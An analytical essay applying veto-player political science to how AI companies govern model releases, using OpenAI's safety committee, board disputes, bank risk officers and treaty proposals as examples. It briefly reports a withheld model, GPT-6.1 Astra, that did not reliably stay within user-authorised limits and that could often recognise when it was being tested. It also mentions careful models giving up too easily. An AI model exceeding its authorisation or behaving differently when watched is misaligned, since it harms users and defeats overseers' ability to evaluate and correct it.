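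Sacks thinks AI companies should manage the safety risks themselves. He was rejecting outside restrictions, so his position allows a company to set up its own veto. People who share it can point to OpenAI, which withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 without an order from any regulator. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised. She also said that a model that is more careful about its limits may give up too easily when a task gets difficult. Company founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week in October welcomed Trump's call for the industry to police itself, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

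The other opponents accept that AI could be catastrophic, but they object that one company's restraint achieves little while its competitors carry on. Rodriguez explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Even if all the companies agreed that slowing down would make AI safer, none would want to go first. OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

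An extra veto at one company makes that company hold back before its rivals do. If a rival then releases a comparable model, some of the harm that the veto was meant to prevent happens anyway. The share that happens anyway is called displacement. With a displacement of 90%, a veto that would have averted 10 disasters without rivals averts one, while the company still bears all the losses from holding back. The company may also lose influence over how other developers behave, as customers and researchers move to firms that care less about safety.

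This group wants a limit that applies to every developer. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Altman both called for AI development to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Amodei also wanted outside evaluation of the industry's models, and Altman endorsed the idea. An evaluator is a veto player only if a release needs its approval. Someone in this group could consistently oppose a new veto at Anthropic alone and support the same veto over every developer, whereas Sacks would not support it even if it covered everyone.

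A broader complaint about vetoes does not depend on any view about AI. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called the United States a "vetocracy", a country in which so many groups can block a decision that the government struggles to act for the majority. One of his examples is the port of Oakland, California, which planned in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for new, larger container ships. Many federal and state agencies had to approve the work, and opponents challenged one plan after another in court. The final plan was not ready until 1994, and the work cost many times the original estimate.

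American government had always had many checks, but Fukuyama argued that they became paralysing when the two parties moved apart and interest groups grew more powerful. Tsebelis likewise argues that the distance between veto players matters as well as their number. For AI companies, the worry is that each new reviewer looks reasonable when added, but nobody ever removes one, and together they make it hard to release anything or to correct a rule that has turned out badly.

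A former chairman of the Space Force Association, a group that supports the American military's space service, has a similar complaint about committees. He argues that "consensus takes time in proportion to the number of people in the room", however urgent the decision. His article, Entrepreneur's *What Chairing the Space Force Association Taught Me About AI Governance*, is about companies that use AI, not those that build it. He also thinks committees spread responsibility so widely that no single person is responsible for catching problems. He proposes that a committee set limits in advance and that one named person make each decision within them, with a fast way to refer anything outside the limits to someone else.

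Silicon Valley's version of this preference is "founder mode", the idea that companies do best when their founders keep firm control. The idea was unexpectedly tested in November 2026, when Nvidia's board announced Huang's resignation, according to Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*. Talking Points Memo's *Techlords and Billionaires Mobilize for Jensen Huang Restoration* reports that some of Huang's supporters argued his real mistake was failing to control his board. Anyone who thinks a founder should not answer to the whole board is unlikely to want him to answer to a safety committee as well.

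### The case that most added vetoes change nothing

Someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still expect a new safety veto to be useless because of absorption. In the hypothetical company with ten weeks of safety testing, a committee chosen by management or the board would probably not have blocked anything that management and the board both wanted.

Fewer people openly defend this view than the others, and it comes mostly from people describing how particular checks failed. Talking Points Memo observes that corporate governance relies on boards, yet powerful chief executives often dominate them. Fan and Nguyen's proposal has the same problem, because a board committee is made up of directors, and whoever elects the directors decides who can sit on it. A law can require a company to have such a committee without making its members any stricter than the rest of the board. If founders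 take the advice of Huang's supporters, they will choose their directors with even more care.

Schuett and colleagues favour ethics boards but recognise the problem. They warn that such a board will find it harder to reduce risk if the company's directors care mainly about profits or prestige, especially since it usually cannot force the directors to do anything. Their list of failures includes Axon, which makes Tasers. In 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Resigning was the strongest protest open to them, but it left only two members for Axon to consult.

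A binding power may not last either. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Two days later he was chief executive again. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the six previous directors to have a seat on the new board. The old board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and was not trying to stop a particular model, so the episode is not a direct test of a safety veto. But anyone who now holds such a veto knows that most of the directors who used a stronger power lost their seats.

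Management can also avoid a veto without removing anyone, because a reviewer who does not know about a release cannot block it. Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

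Anthropic and OpenAI's requests for outside oversight have also drawn criticism. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A company that helps write the rules for its reviewer can influence the outcome without choosing the reviewer, for example by limiting which models the reviewer sees or how long the reviewer has to study them.

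People who reach this conclusion disagree about what to do. Some would drop the new veto, since a committee that never disagrees with management still takes time and may reassure the public for no reason. Others would keep it but have someone outside the company appoint the committee. Stokel-Walker asked of Anthropic "who actually gets to say no?" when commercial interests and the company's mission collide. On this view, the answer depends less on how many people have a veto than on who chose them and who can replace them.

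### Where the views part

Much of the dispute comes down to six questions, and someone could side with supporters of a new veto on some and with opponents on others.

1. Disagreement: would a new veto holder ever refuse something that the existing decision-makers approve? Toner expects people with other perspectives to see things differently, while those who think added vetoes change nothing expect the appointer to choose someone who agrees.
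2. Defaults: what happens when the veto holders do not agree? A reviewer has much more power if a model stays unreleased until everyone consents than if it goes out unless someone acts in time.
3. Errors: how many false stops, meaning blocked releases that would have been safe, would a veto cause for each harmful release it prevented? Huang and Christiano would answer differently even if they agreed about the quality of the tests, because they disagree about how common and how serious the harmful releases are.
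4. Care: do extra reviewers make everyone more careful, or does each rely on the others? Schuett and colleagues worry that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they count on the ethics board, though some supporters argue that a veto concentrates responsibility in the person who holds it.
5. Delay: what does a company lose by waiting, and what can it learn or repair in the meantime? A month spent fixing a security flaw is worth more than a month spent waiting for a committee to meet.
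6. Rivals: how much of the harm averted by a veto would happen anyway because another company releases a comparable model? If the answer is nearly all of it, a veto at one company accomplishes little even when its holder is independent and right.

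## Whether a new veto holder would disagree with those who already decide

A new safety veto blocks additional proposals only if its holder sometimes rejects what every existing veto holder accepts. Companies rarely publish how their reviewers vote, so most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from governments, whose laws anyone can count and whose parties state their positions publicly.

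### The same veto in different hands

Germany's upper chamber, the Bundesrat, represents the state governments, and slightly more than half of the federal laws passed between 1949 and 1998 needed its consent. When Social Democrats and Greens formed a national government in 1998, states on their side held 35 of the chamber's 69 votes. The chamber could refuse the government's bills, but the same parties controlled both, so its veto added no separate constraint. The governing parties then lost one state election after another, and by April 2002 their states had 16 votes and the opposition's had 35. The chamber's legal powers had not changed, but its majority now wanted different laws from the government.

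Merkel (2003), in *Institutions and Reform Policy*, warns that just counting veto players can give arbitrary results. He also describes how German governments got around a hostile Bundesrat by splitting bills so that only one part needed its consent. If only new models go to the safety committee, a company could similarly avoid review by releasing a new model as an update to an old one.

The chamber could even block a bill that few members opposed. Some state coalitions included both government and opposition parties, and these coalitions had agreed to abstain whenever they could not settle on a common view. Since a bill needed yes votes from a majority of the whole chamber, an abstention had the same effect as a no. A safety committee with the same voting rule could stop a release because its members were undecided.

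### Labour laws and other reforms

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, looked for the same effect across 15 Western European countries. Using an International Labour Organization database and a legal encyclopedia, he counted 75 significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions from 1981 to 1991. He used existing expert ratings of parties on a left-right scale to measure the distance between the most left-wing and the most right-wing party in each government. Governments whose parties stood further apart produced fewer laws. On average, the most divided government passed about one labour law fewer than a single-party government, a sizeable difference given that countries averaged five such laws over the decade.

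Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that this result depends heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them lasted a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws. Without those four, the effect of distance is no longer statistically significant.

Angelova, Bäck and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017). They read more than 1,000 periodic reports on 13 countries and recorded about 5,600 social, tax, labour and economic reforms over 20 years. Across all governments, they found no effect of the distance between the parties' positions. But in "minimal winning" cabinets, which have a parliamentary majority and would lose it if any party left, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties agreed to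 about 14 when they were furthest apart.

The exception makes sense because the parties in government are not the same as the veto players in oversized coalitions and minority governments. An oversized coalition includes a party that the others can outvote, and a minority government needs votes from parties outside the cabinet. In Tsebelis's own data, the effect is likewise significant only in minimal winning cabinets. A safety committee that management can bypass resembles the extra party in an oversized coalition because it may disagree often and strongly without changing what happens.

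### How much each extra veto adds

Even if a new player's views are unrelated to those of the existing players, each addition matters less than the one before. Witold Henisz's *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000) builds this into an index of political constraints. His model places the status quo and each player's preferred policy at random on a line. If the status quo lies between two players' preferred policies, any change moves policy further from what one of them wants, so nothing can pass.

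The *n* players and the status quo make *n* + 1 points in random order along a line, and change is possible only if the status quo comes first or last. The chance of deadlock is therefore (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). The same reasoning gives the chance that a newcomer is absorbed, which on a line means falling between existing players.

| Players with a veto | Chance that nothing can change | Added by the newest player | Chance that the others absorb the newest player |
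|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | – |
| 2 | 33% | 33 points | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 17 points | 33% |
| 4 | 60% | 10 points | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 7 points | 60% |

The fifth veto player adds a fifth as much constraint as the second. Henisz also corrected for party loyalty by counting a legislature as a check on the executive only if a different party controlled it. He found that countries with tighter constraints tended to grow faster, and he attributed this to investors trusting governments that could not easily change the rules.

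The random draw overstates the chance that a new veto at an AI company would make a difference, because it assumes that the newcomer's preferences are unrelated to those of the existing players. If management picks the committee, the chance of absorption is higher than in the table. An outside body that deliberately chose someone stricter than all the existing players could reduce that chance to zero, however many vetoes already existed.

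### When more veto players bring more change

After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, countries with more veto players often reformed their economies faster. Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, studied 24 of these countries, with 282 yearly observations. They measured veto players with Henisz's index and reform with a rating by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, rescaled to run from 0 (an unreformed socialist economy) to 100.

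When reform was near 0, more veto players went with more change. An increase of one standard deviation in the veto player index went with about 2 extra points of movement a year, when the average country moved 3.8. The effect shrank as reform advanced and turned negative somewhere between 43 and 51, depending on the statistical model. For reforms that few people opposed, such as selling off small shops, it stayed positive until about 83. For restructuring state enterprises, which threatened many jobs, it turned negative at about 40.

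Their 2007 explanation depended on the new veto holder wanting change in the same direction and having the power to propose it. Suppose a president who governs alone wants modest reform. If a parliament that wants a lot of reform gains a veto and the right to make proposals, it can propose more than he would have chosen, and he will accept because he still prefers it to socialism. In the ten-week example, the testing committee likewise raised a 2-week rule to 9 weeks.

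*The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky, 2010) uses a formal model to show that extra veto players can weaken special interests that profit from half-finished reform. In the model, extra veto players also make a reform less likely to be reversed once it is in place. An AI company faces similar interests, such as investors who want a quick release, and they may find it harder to win over both a chief executive and a committee than a chief executive alone.

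Neither version contradicts the claim that a veto matters only if its holder wants something different. The added players made a difference because they wanted more reform than the others or were harder to capture. The statistical evidence is less secure than the models. The 2007 paper controlled for wealth, distance from the West and the share of seats held by communists, among other things, but countries eager for reform may also have been eager to divide power. It also measured the size of each year's change regardless of direction, so a step back towards socialism counted as change too.

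### Knowing what a veto player wants

All this research depends on knowing what the players want, which nobody can observe directly. Ganghof objects that researchers often infer preferences from the very decisions they are trying to explain. If a law passes, they conclude that the veto players wanted it, and if it fails, that one of them did not. A flexible enough researcher can always find some veto player to account for the result. When a British single-party government made concessions on pensions, for instance, one scholar split the executive into several players, so the veto explanation still fit. Ganghof suggests that ministers may simply have learned more about how the reform would hurt them.

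Beliefs can also change for everyone at once. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts as large as those of Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives. Tsebelis wrote that partisanship was "immaterial" once those governments had decided to cut. Ganghof argues that they decided to because finance ministers everywhere had changed their minds about what high rates would do. An alarming test result could likewise change the minds of both a company's management and its safety committee, and their agreement would then tell an observer little about how often they usually agree.

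The status quo is just as hard to locate. Tsebelis had to assume that it was not on his left-right scale. Ganghof doubts that this kind of test could ever refute the theory, since researchers would blame the scale for a failure.

The closest thing to a direct reply to Ganghof is *Veto Players, Reform Processes and Policy Change* (Tsebelis, König and Debus, 2010). In it, they review a book of new studies and list identifying veto players' preferences first among three central issues for the field, thereby accepting much of his point. Better data are a fuller answer. Angelova and colleagues took each party's position from its election manifesto and used the average position of the previous four years' governments as the status quo. Neither measure depends on the reforms they counted, and the theory in its general form failed their test. Tsebelis tried to avoid the problem in *Constitutional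 Rigidity Matters*, which compares 94 democracies by how hard their rules make it to amend the constitution. He argues that easy rules are necessary for significant amendments but do not guarantee them. Similarly, we can tell from a safety committee's formal powers what it could stop, but not whether it would want to.

Ganghof's article also gives a reason to expect more disagreement than absorption implies. People who appoint a judge may choose someone who shares their goals, but the judge's job leads to different decisions. German parties and judges both believed in taxing all kinds of income equally. The parties usually compromised on that principle because they also had to consider budgets and elections, while the constitutional court had to ask what the law could justify. The court became a crucial veto player on taxes. A director who shares management's hopes for a model might likewise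 refuse it if her only task were to judge whether it was safe and she would not lose her job for refusing.

Holders who want the same outcome can also differ in how much they will give up to reach agreement. Ganghof calls this the sacrifice ratio, the furthest a player will let the outcome lie from her ideal divided by the distance between her ideal and the status quo. In the ten-week example, a committee that wants 9 weeks of testing is one week from the status quo. With a ratio of 1, as the basic theory assumes, it will accept as few as 8. If its members expect to be blamed for anything that goes wrong, their ratio may be 0.6, and they will hold out for 8.4. If they badly want to keep their seats, it may be 2, and they will accept 7.

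### Risk officers at banks

The closest evidence from companies concerns banks, where a chief risk officer may argue against loans and trades that earn colleagues their bonuses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

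Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share performance during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk the next, meaning smaller losses on the worst days for their shares. They also earned a higher return on their assets, so the extra control does not seem to have cost them much.

Doing well in the crisis cannot have caused a bank's high score several years earlier, but a cautious chief executive could have caused both. One bank's chief executive might distrust risky mortgages and hire a well-paid risk officer who shares that view, while another's likes them and keeps the risk officer in a junior post. The cautious bank would have the higher score and do better in the crisis even if its risk officer never stopped a loan. The same correlation between scores and crisis performance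 can therefore appear whether the risk officer is effective or absorbed, meaning that they already agree with the chief executive.

Comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences between banks, but a new chief executive can change a bank's appetite for risk and its risk officer at the same time. The evidence would be better if a regulator made some banks strengthen risk management and left similar banks alone. A risk officer with high rank, good pay and experience may also prevent losses by persuading people, without a veto, so the study supports giving reviewers standing and independence more directly than it supports giving them the power to refuse.

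### A decision the directors could not sustain

OpenAI's directors disagreed with their chief executive, Sam Altman, strongly enough to dismiss him in November 2023, but he was back within days. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how often a safety committee would disagree with management. It does show that a legally sound decision can be reversed when staff and investors oppose it.

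In the setter model, people will accept more to avoid a worse fallback. When the directors voted, standing firm meant that OpenAI would have a new chief executive. The staff had no vote, but once nearly all of them had threatened to leave for Microsoft, standing firm meant that OpenAI would lose almost everyone. To hold out, the directors would have needed enough people willing to stay, funding that did not depend on investors who wanted Altman back, and an explanation that persuaded the staff.

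A veto over one model is much easier to use. If a committee refuses a release, the company keeps its chief executive, existing products and payroll, and few engineers would resign over a month's wait. Pressure on the committee would grow with the length of the delay and the money at stake. People may also try to abolish a veto that obstructs them for long enough. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) note that Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished institutional veto players of the kind that Australia and Germany have kept, and that the difficulty of changing the constitution probably does not fully explain the difference.

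### The record of OpenAI's committee

Whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would halt a release against management's wishes depends partly on what other positions its members hold. All the original members except the chair, Zico Kolter, were also directors of the company. A director who has approved a business plan built around a new model may find it awkward to stop that model later as a committee member. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

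Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the foundation's board, but they can still be informed about the company. Both can observe the company board's meetings, and Kolter has access to what that board learns about safety decisions. They also keep some financial interest in the company through the foundation, which owns 26% of it. If the committee has five members and decides by majority, the two need the vote of at least one member who sits on both boards to carry a decision.

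Christiano's appointment is the best sign that the committee might disagree with management. He made his doubts about the industry's safety public when he joined, before voting on anything, so they meet Ganghof's requirement that evidence of preferences come from something other than the decisions themselves. However, this is evidence about only one member, and his general worry about the industry is not enough to predict which models he would refuse.

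The committee's past decisions are mostly secret. Kolter told O'Brien in 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain protections in place, but, citing confidentiality, would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. His testimony that it formally requested a delay twice is the strongest evidence that the committee has wanted something management had not already offered. The strength of that evidence depends on which models the requests concerned, how long the delays were, and whether management would have waited anyway, none of which is public.

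Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told O'Brien that the new commitments could be a very big deal or just words on paper, and that nobody yet knew which. Aprill said outsiders cannot easily judge how well a company is governed, because the law does not require it to publish much.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

Even a complete list of refusals would not settle the matter, because a committee that has never refused anything may still have changed a great deal. *Veto Bargaining* (Cameron 2000) analyses this effect for American presidents. In its simplest model, Congress sets the agenda and knows what the president wants, so it passes only bills he will sign. He never vetoes a bill, but his power to do so can still affect which bills Congress passes.

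The ten-week example works the same way. Management knows what each committee will accept, so the committee that wants 9 weeks and the committee that wants 6.5 both approve every proposal. But only the first has lengthened testing, by two weeks for every release.

One reason presidents veto bills is uncertainty. In a richer version of Cameron's model, Congress and the president are unsure whose votes would decide an attempt to override a veto, so either side can misjudge. The number of vetoes therefore partly reflects how predictable the veto holder is. A safety committee that publishes exact standards may veto very little because management knows in advance what will fail, while a committee with vague standards might veto more often and have less influence.

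To tell an anticipated veto from an absorbed one, an outsider would need to see what management planned before it took the committee into account.

| Evidence | If the others absorb the committee | If management anticipates its veto |
|---|---|---|
| Release plans before and after management learns the committee's standards | Stay the same | Move towards the committee's standards |
| Plans after stricter members join | Stay the same | Become stricter |
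| Similar releases that do and do not need consent | Have the same protections | Have stronger protections where consent is needed |
| Members' opinions, recorded before they hear management's | Match management's or are more lenient | Are stricter in some cases |

None of this evidence is conclusive alone. Plans may become stricter because the models have become more dangerous, so it helps to compare releases of similar models that do and do not need consent. Management may also send its more worrying models to the committee and keep routine ones away, as German governments did with their bills, which would make the committee look more influential than it is.

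Keeping such a record would not be difficult. Management could file a dated release plan before speaking to the committee, and members could write down their own views before hearing a recommendation. A company worried about confidentiality could wait a year and publish only how many plans the committee saw, how many changed afterwards, and by how much. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, apparently without the committee having to act. A dated plan would help to show whether management had expected the committee to refuse or had decided on its own to withhold the model.

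## What happens when the veto holders do not agree

A veto holder who disagrees with the others can only keep things as they are. Whether that protects anyone depends on what happens without an agreement. If a new model stays inside the company until every veto player consents, one refusal prevents any harm its release would have caused. But if customers already use the model, a veto holder who refuses to withdraw it can keep it on the market.

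| Proposed change | What continues if one veto holder refuses |
|---|---|
| Release a new model | The model stays unreleased |
| Withdraw a public model | Customers keep using it |
| Patch a flaw in a public model | The flaw stays |
| Stop a training run | The run goes on |
| Lengthen safety testing | The shorter test stays |
| Shorten safety testing | The longer test stays |

Suppose a company discovers that its public model will help users break into computer networks. A patch would fix this but make the model worse at ordinary programming, so the head of product vetoes it and the flaw remains. To avoid this, the company can let its head of safety withdraw a model or halt a training run alone, and require everyone's consent to start again. Once she has acted, the shutdown is the status quo, so the people who want to resume need her agreement.

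### A two-week rule that nobody can change

Suppose a company tests every new model for 2 weeks. Its safety committee wants 8 weeks, management wants 1, and both must agree to any change. The committee would accept anything from 2 to 14 weeks, and management anything from 0 to 2. Only the existing rule lies in both ranges, so the winset is empty and the rule stays at 2 weeks.

The committee's veto stops management from cutting testing to 1 week, but it saves only one week of testing, and the committee wanted six more.

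With these two players, no rule between 1 and 8 weeks can be changed, and adding veto players can widen that range but not narrow it. If a second reviewer who wants 12 weeks gains a veto, the range becomes 1 to 12. A company with a 10-week rule would then have to keep it, even though management and the committee both want a shorter one. If a sales director who wants no compulsory testing gains a veto, the range extends down to 0, and a half-week rule would stay in place even though management and the committee both want a longer one.

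A single reviewer can block both tighter and looser rules if the rules have several parts. For example, a reviewer who is strict about biological weapons but thinks manipulation tests waste time may block proposals to shorten the biological weapons test or lengthen the manipulation test.

### Rules that weaken while their wording stays the same

A rule may come to have different effects even when nobody can change it. The American Prospect gives the example of the US minimum wage, which loses value through inflation whenever Congress fails to raise it. Political scientists call this policy drift.

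Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the idea to explain why American social programmes protected people less well than before, even though most had survived decades of attempts to cut them. Jobs and families had become less stable, and the programmes had not adjusted. Opponents of the welfare state could get this result without winning a vote, because they only had to block updates, which is easy in a system with as many veto players as the American one.

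Hacker's clearest case is a 1974 law on workplace benefits, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid for them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and state rules covered fewer and fewer workers. After that, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause. Hacker accepts that some drift is accidental, but he objects to studies that count only the laws that pass, because they make the defeat of health care reform in the early 1990s look like "a nonevent".

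Drift is one of four kinds of policy change in Hacker's account, and opponents of a policy choose among them according to how easy each one is. If they can change the rule openly, they revise it. If they cannot, but the rule gives the people applying it a lot of discretion, they apply it differently, which he calls conversion. If they can pass new rules but not repeal the old one, they add a competing rule, which he calls layering. Drift is most likely when the rule is hard to change and leaves little room for interpretation.

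A veto over the text of a safety policy would therefore stop open revision but not conversion or drift. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows conversion, because Altman or his delegate could accept weaker safeguards as sufficient without changing the text. The company's separate Frontier Governance Framework looks more like layering.

Safety rules written for weaker models can also drift, becoming weaker each time the models improve even if nobody changes them. A fixed two weeks of testing gives less assurance if a model can often recognise a test, as testers found OpenAI's Astra could, than if it behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking. Management therefore does not have to ask for a weaker rule.

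Some rules become stricter if they are left unchanged. If a company must review every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, the review may cover only the most advanced models at first and ordinary ones as well a few years later. The strictest reviewer then gains from this drift and has a reason to block an update to the rule.

### Why the side that gains will not correct it

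*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) models this problem formally. In the model, a law can change only if legislators on both the left and the right consent. The outcome depends on the law and on conditions, which shift by an amount γ (gamma) from one period to the next, in either direction with equal probability. Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and the one she wants.

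Suppose that by next year, the testing required by the two-week rule will reveal either as much as 1 week does today or as much as 3 weeks do. Management would block any correction in the first case because it would have exactly what it wanted, and the committee would block any correction in the second because the testing would be closer to the 8 weeks it wants.

Yet before they know which way conditions will move, both would gain from a promise to hold testing at the equivalent of 2 of today's weeks. Without the promise, the committee's loss is 36 this year and will be 49 or 25 next year, which averages 37. Over the two years, the promise would lower the committee's expected loss from 73 to 72 and management's from 3 to 2. But neither can trust the other to keep the promise, since whoever benefits from the shift will want to break it.

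Callander and Krehbiel's solution is for both sides to delegate the rule to an independent agency that can adjust it as conditions change. Neither side can take the power back without the other's consent, so the need for both sides' consent, which used to block corrections, now protects the agency that makes them. Callander said in an interview with Andrews (2015), in *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics*, that politicians who disagree about whether the top tax rate should be 39% or 33% can still agree that its effects should not swing as the economy changes.

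Management and the committee will both accept an agency only if its preference is close to the existing rule. If management wants *l* weeks, the committee wants *r* and the rule is *s*, the agency's preference must lie between *r* − √((*r* − *s*)² + γ²/2) and *l* + √((*s* − *l*)² + γ²/2). Here, that range is about 1.96 to 2.22 weeks. Delegation can keep a lax rule from getting laxer, but it cannot bring the rule near the committee's 8 weeks.

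The model assumes that drift is equally likely to go either way, which fits AI less well. If everyone expects stronger models to make 2 weeks of testing worth only 1 week, management's total loss is 1 if nobody acts and 2 if an agency holds the standard at 2 weeks. Management would then accept only an agency that aimed for about 1.7 weeks or less. The committee would have to give up some testing this year to avoid losing more next year. It would get a better deal by proposing an agency early, before management knows that drift will go in management's favour.

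Drift can also hurt everyone, which makes agreement easier. If an old test no longer finds anything but still takes two weeks, management has as much reason as the committee to replace it. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* presents a later formal model in which policies fit a changing world less well over time, and it also reaches very different conclusions about gridlock than the usual ones.

### Preferring an option because it is already there

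Deadlock becomes more likely if veto holders are attached to the existing rule for its own sake. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) used a questionnaire to ask 486 students to make decisions about investments, jobs, budgets and other matters. Some students saw the options with one described as the current arrangement, while others saw the same options without that label.

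In one question, students chose how a highway commission should divide its safety research budget between cars and roads. When none of the four options was the existing split, 18% chose 70% for cars and 30% for roads. When that was the existing split, 52% chose it. When a different option was the existing split, 16% did.

Across all the questions, the share of students who chose an option was about 17 percentage points higher when it was the status quo than when another option was. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that if two options would split the vote evenly when neither was the status quo, making one the status quo would give it 59% of the vote. With four equally popular options, the status quo would get 38.5% and the others 20.5% each. The advantage was proportionally largest for unpopular options.

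The old arrangement also influenced students who rejected it. Students acting as a water commissioner during a drought allotted a town 153,000 acre-feet on average if the previous commissioner had allotted it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had allotted it 300,000. About a quarter of the difference between the old allotments carried over to the new ones. If testing rules worked the same way, a reviewer who inherited a 10-week rule would want about two weeks more than one who inherited a 2-week rule, given the same evidence.

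Students had nothing at stake in these answers, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. Only about 3% of Harvard employees changed health plans in a year. The rest may simply have liked their plans, so the researchers compared existing members with newcomers, who had no existing plan to keep. In 1986, 9.8% of new members chose the dominant plan of 1980, but 31% of existing members still had it. Newcomers were younger, but the gap held within every age group. Some of the gap may be sensible, since changing plans could mean changing doctors.

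The experiments have held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) published their plans in advance, then repeated four of the questions with just over 600 American participants. They found strong support for the bias in three, including the one about the safety budget, but not in the fourth, about the colour of a car.

People may also prefer doing nothing to doing something, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Xiao and colleagues cite experiments by Ritov and Baron, who found that people often regret a bad outcome more when it follows from something they did than from something they failed to do. Some evidence suggests that the two biases operate separately.

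If a release needs a safety reviewer's signature, signing is an action and withholding the signature is not, so omission bias favours caution. If the release goes ahead unless she objects within five days, objecting is the action, and the same bias favours the release. The deadline weakens her position in two ways, because her silence counts as consent and she may also be more reluctant to object.

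### "No release" or "keep pace"

These biases would make companies more cautious if decision-makers regarded an unreleased model as the status quo. But they may regard keeping up with competitors as the status quo, in which case anyone who asks for a delay has to justify it. Xiao and colleagues describe a common explanation for the bias, that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A company that thinks of its market position as something it already has will count a late release as a loss rather than a missed gain.

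The experiments did not involve AI companies, so they cannot show whether people there see continued progress or an unreleased model as the default. The way people in the industry talk suggests that many of them see continued progress as normal. Those who want restraint ask for a "pause" or a "slowdown", the word OpenAI used when it interrupted its own training. When Google promised to "recalibrate" its risk level after ChatGPT appeared, it was also measuring its position against a rival's. At most companies, a model still formally stays unreleased by default, so a reviewer could have a strong veto on paper and yet feel that using it means disrupting everyone's plans.

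A company could test whether its reviewers favor the status quo by adapting another question from Samuelson and Zeckhauser. They told some students that their firm had an older office and could move to a better one, and told others that it had the better office and could move to the older one. The first group would pay about 10% more to move in, while the second wanted a cut of about 22% to move out, both measured against the better office's rent. The company could ask half its reviewers whether to release a model, and the other half whether to withdraw it if it were already public. If the two groups judged the same evidence differently, the starting point would explain at least part of the difference. Withdrawing a model causes problems that withholding it does not, such as breaking customers' software, so the reviewers would need instructions to ignore those.

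### Rules that expire

The surest way to deal with a bad default is to choose a different one in advance. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose to do this for a treaty on AI. Each AI chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that enforces rules on what the chip may compute, such as a limit on large training runs. Each member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to digitally sign every change to the rules, so any one of them could veto it.

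Each version of the rules would expire, for example after three months. If the approvers had not signed a new version by then, the chips would lock down or revert to a baseline. The baseline would be a stricter set of rules, agreed at the start, that still permitted small computations. An approver who benefited from an outdated rule could not keep it by refusing to negotiate. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because later rules could not take away the computations it permits. They warn that the baseline would be technically very hard to build into early versions of the system, which would probably have to lock down instead.

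A lockdown lets any approver threaten the others. An approver that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign anything and so disable everyone else's. The proposal therefore lets some fraction of the approvers extend the current version of the rules, but any choice of fraction has drawbacks. If one signature is enough, any approver can keep an outdated rule in force. It could also agree to a stricter version in public and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres, whose chips would have no way to detect the newer version. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, two approvers can threaten the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest using signing devices that number everything they sign, which might prevent secret extensions, but they leave the details to further research.

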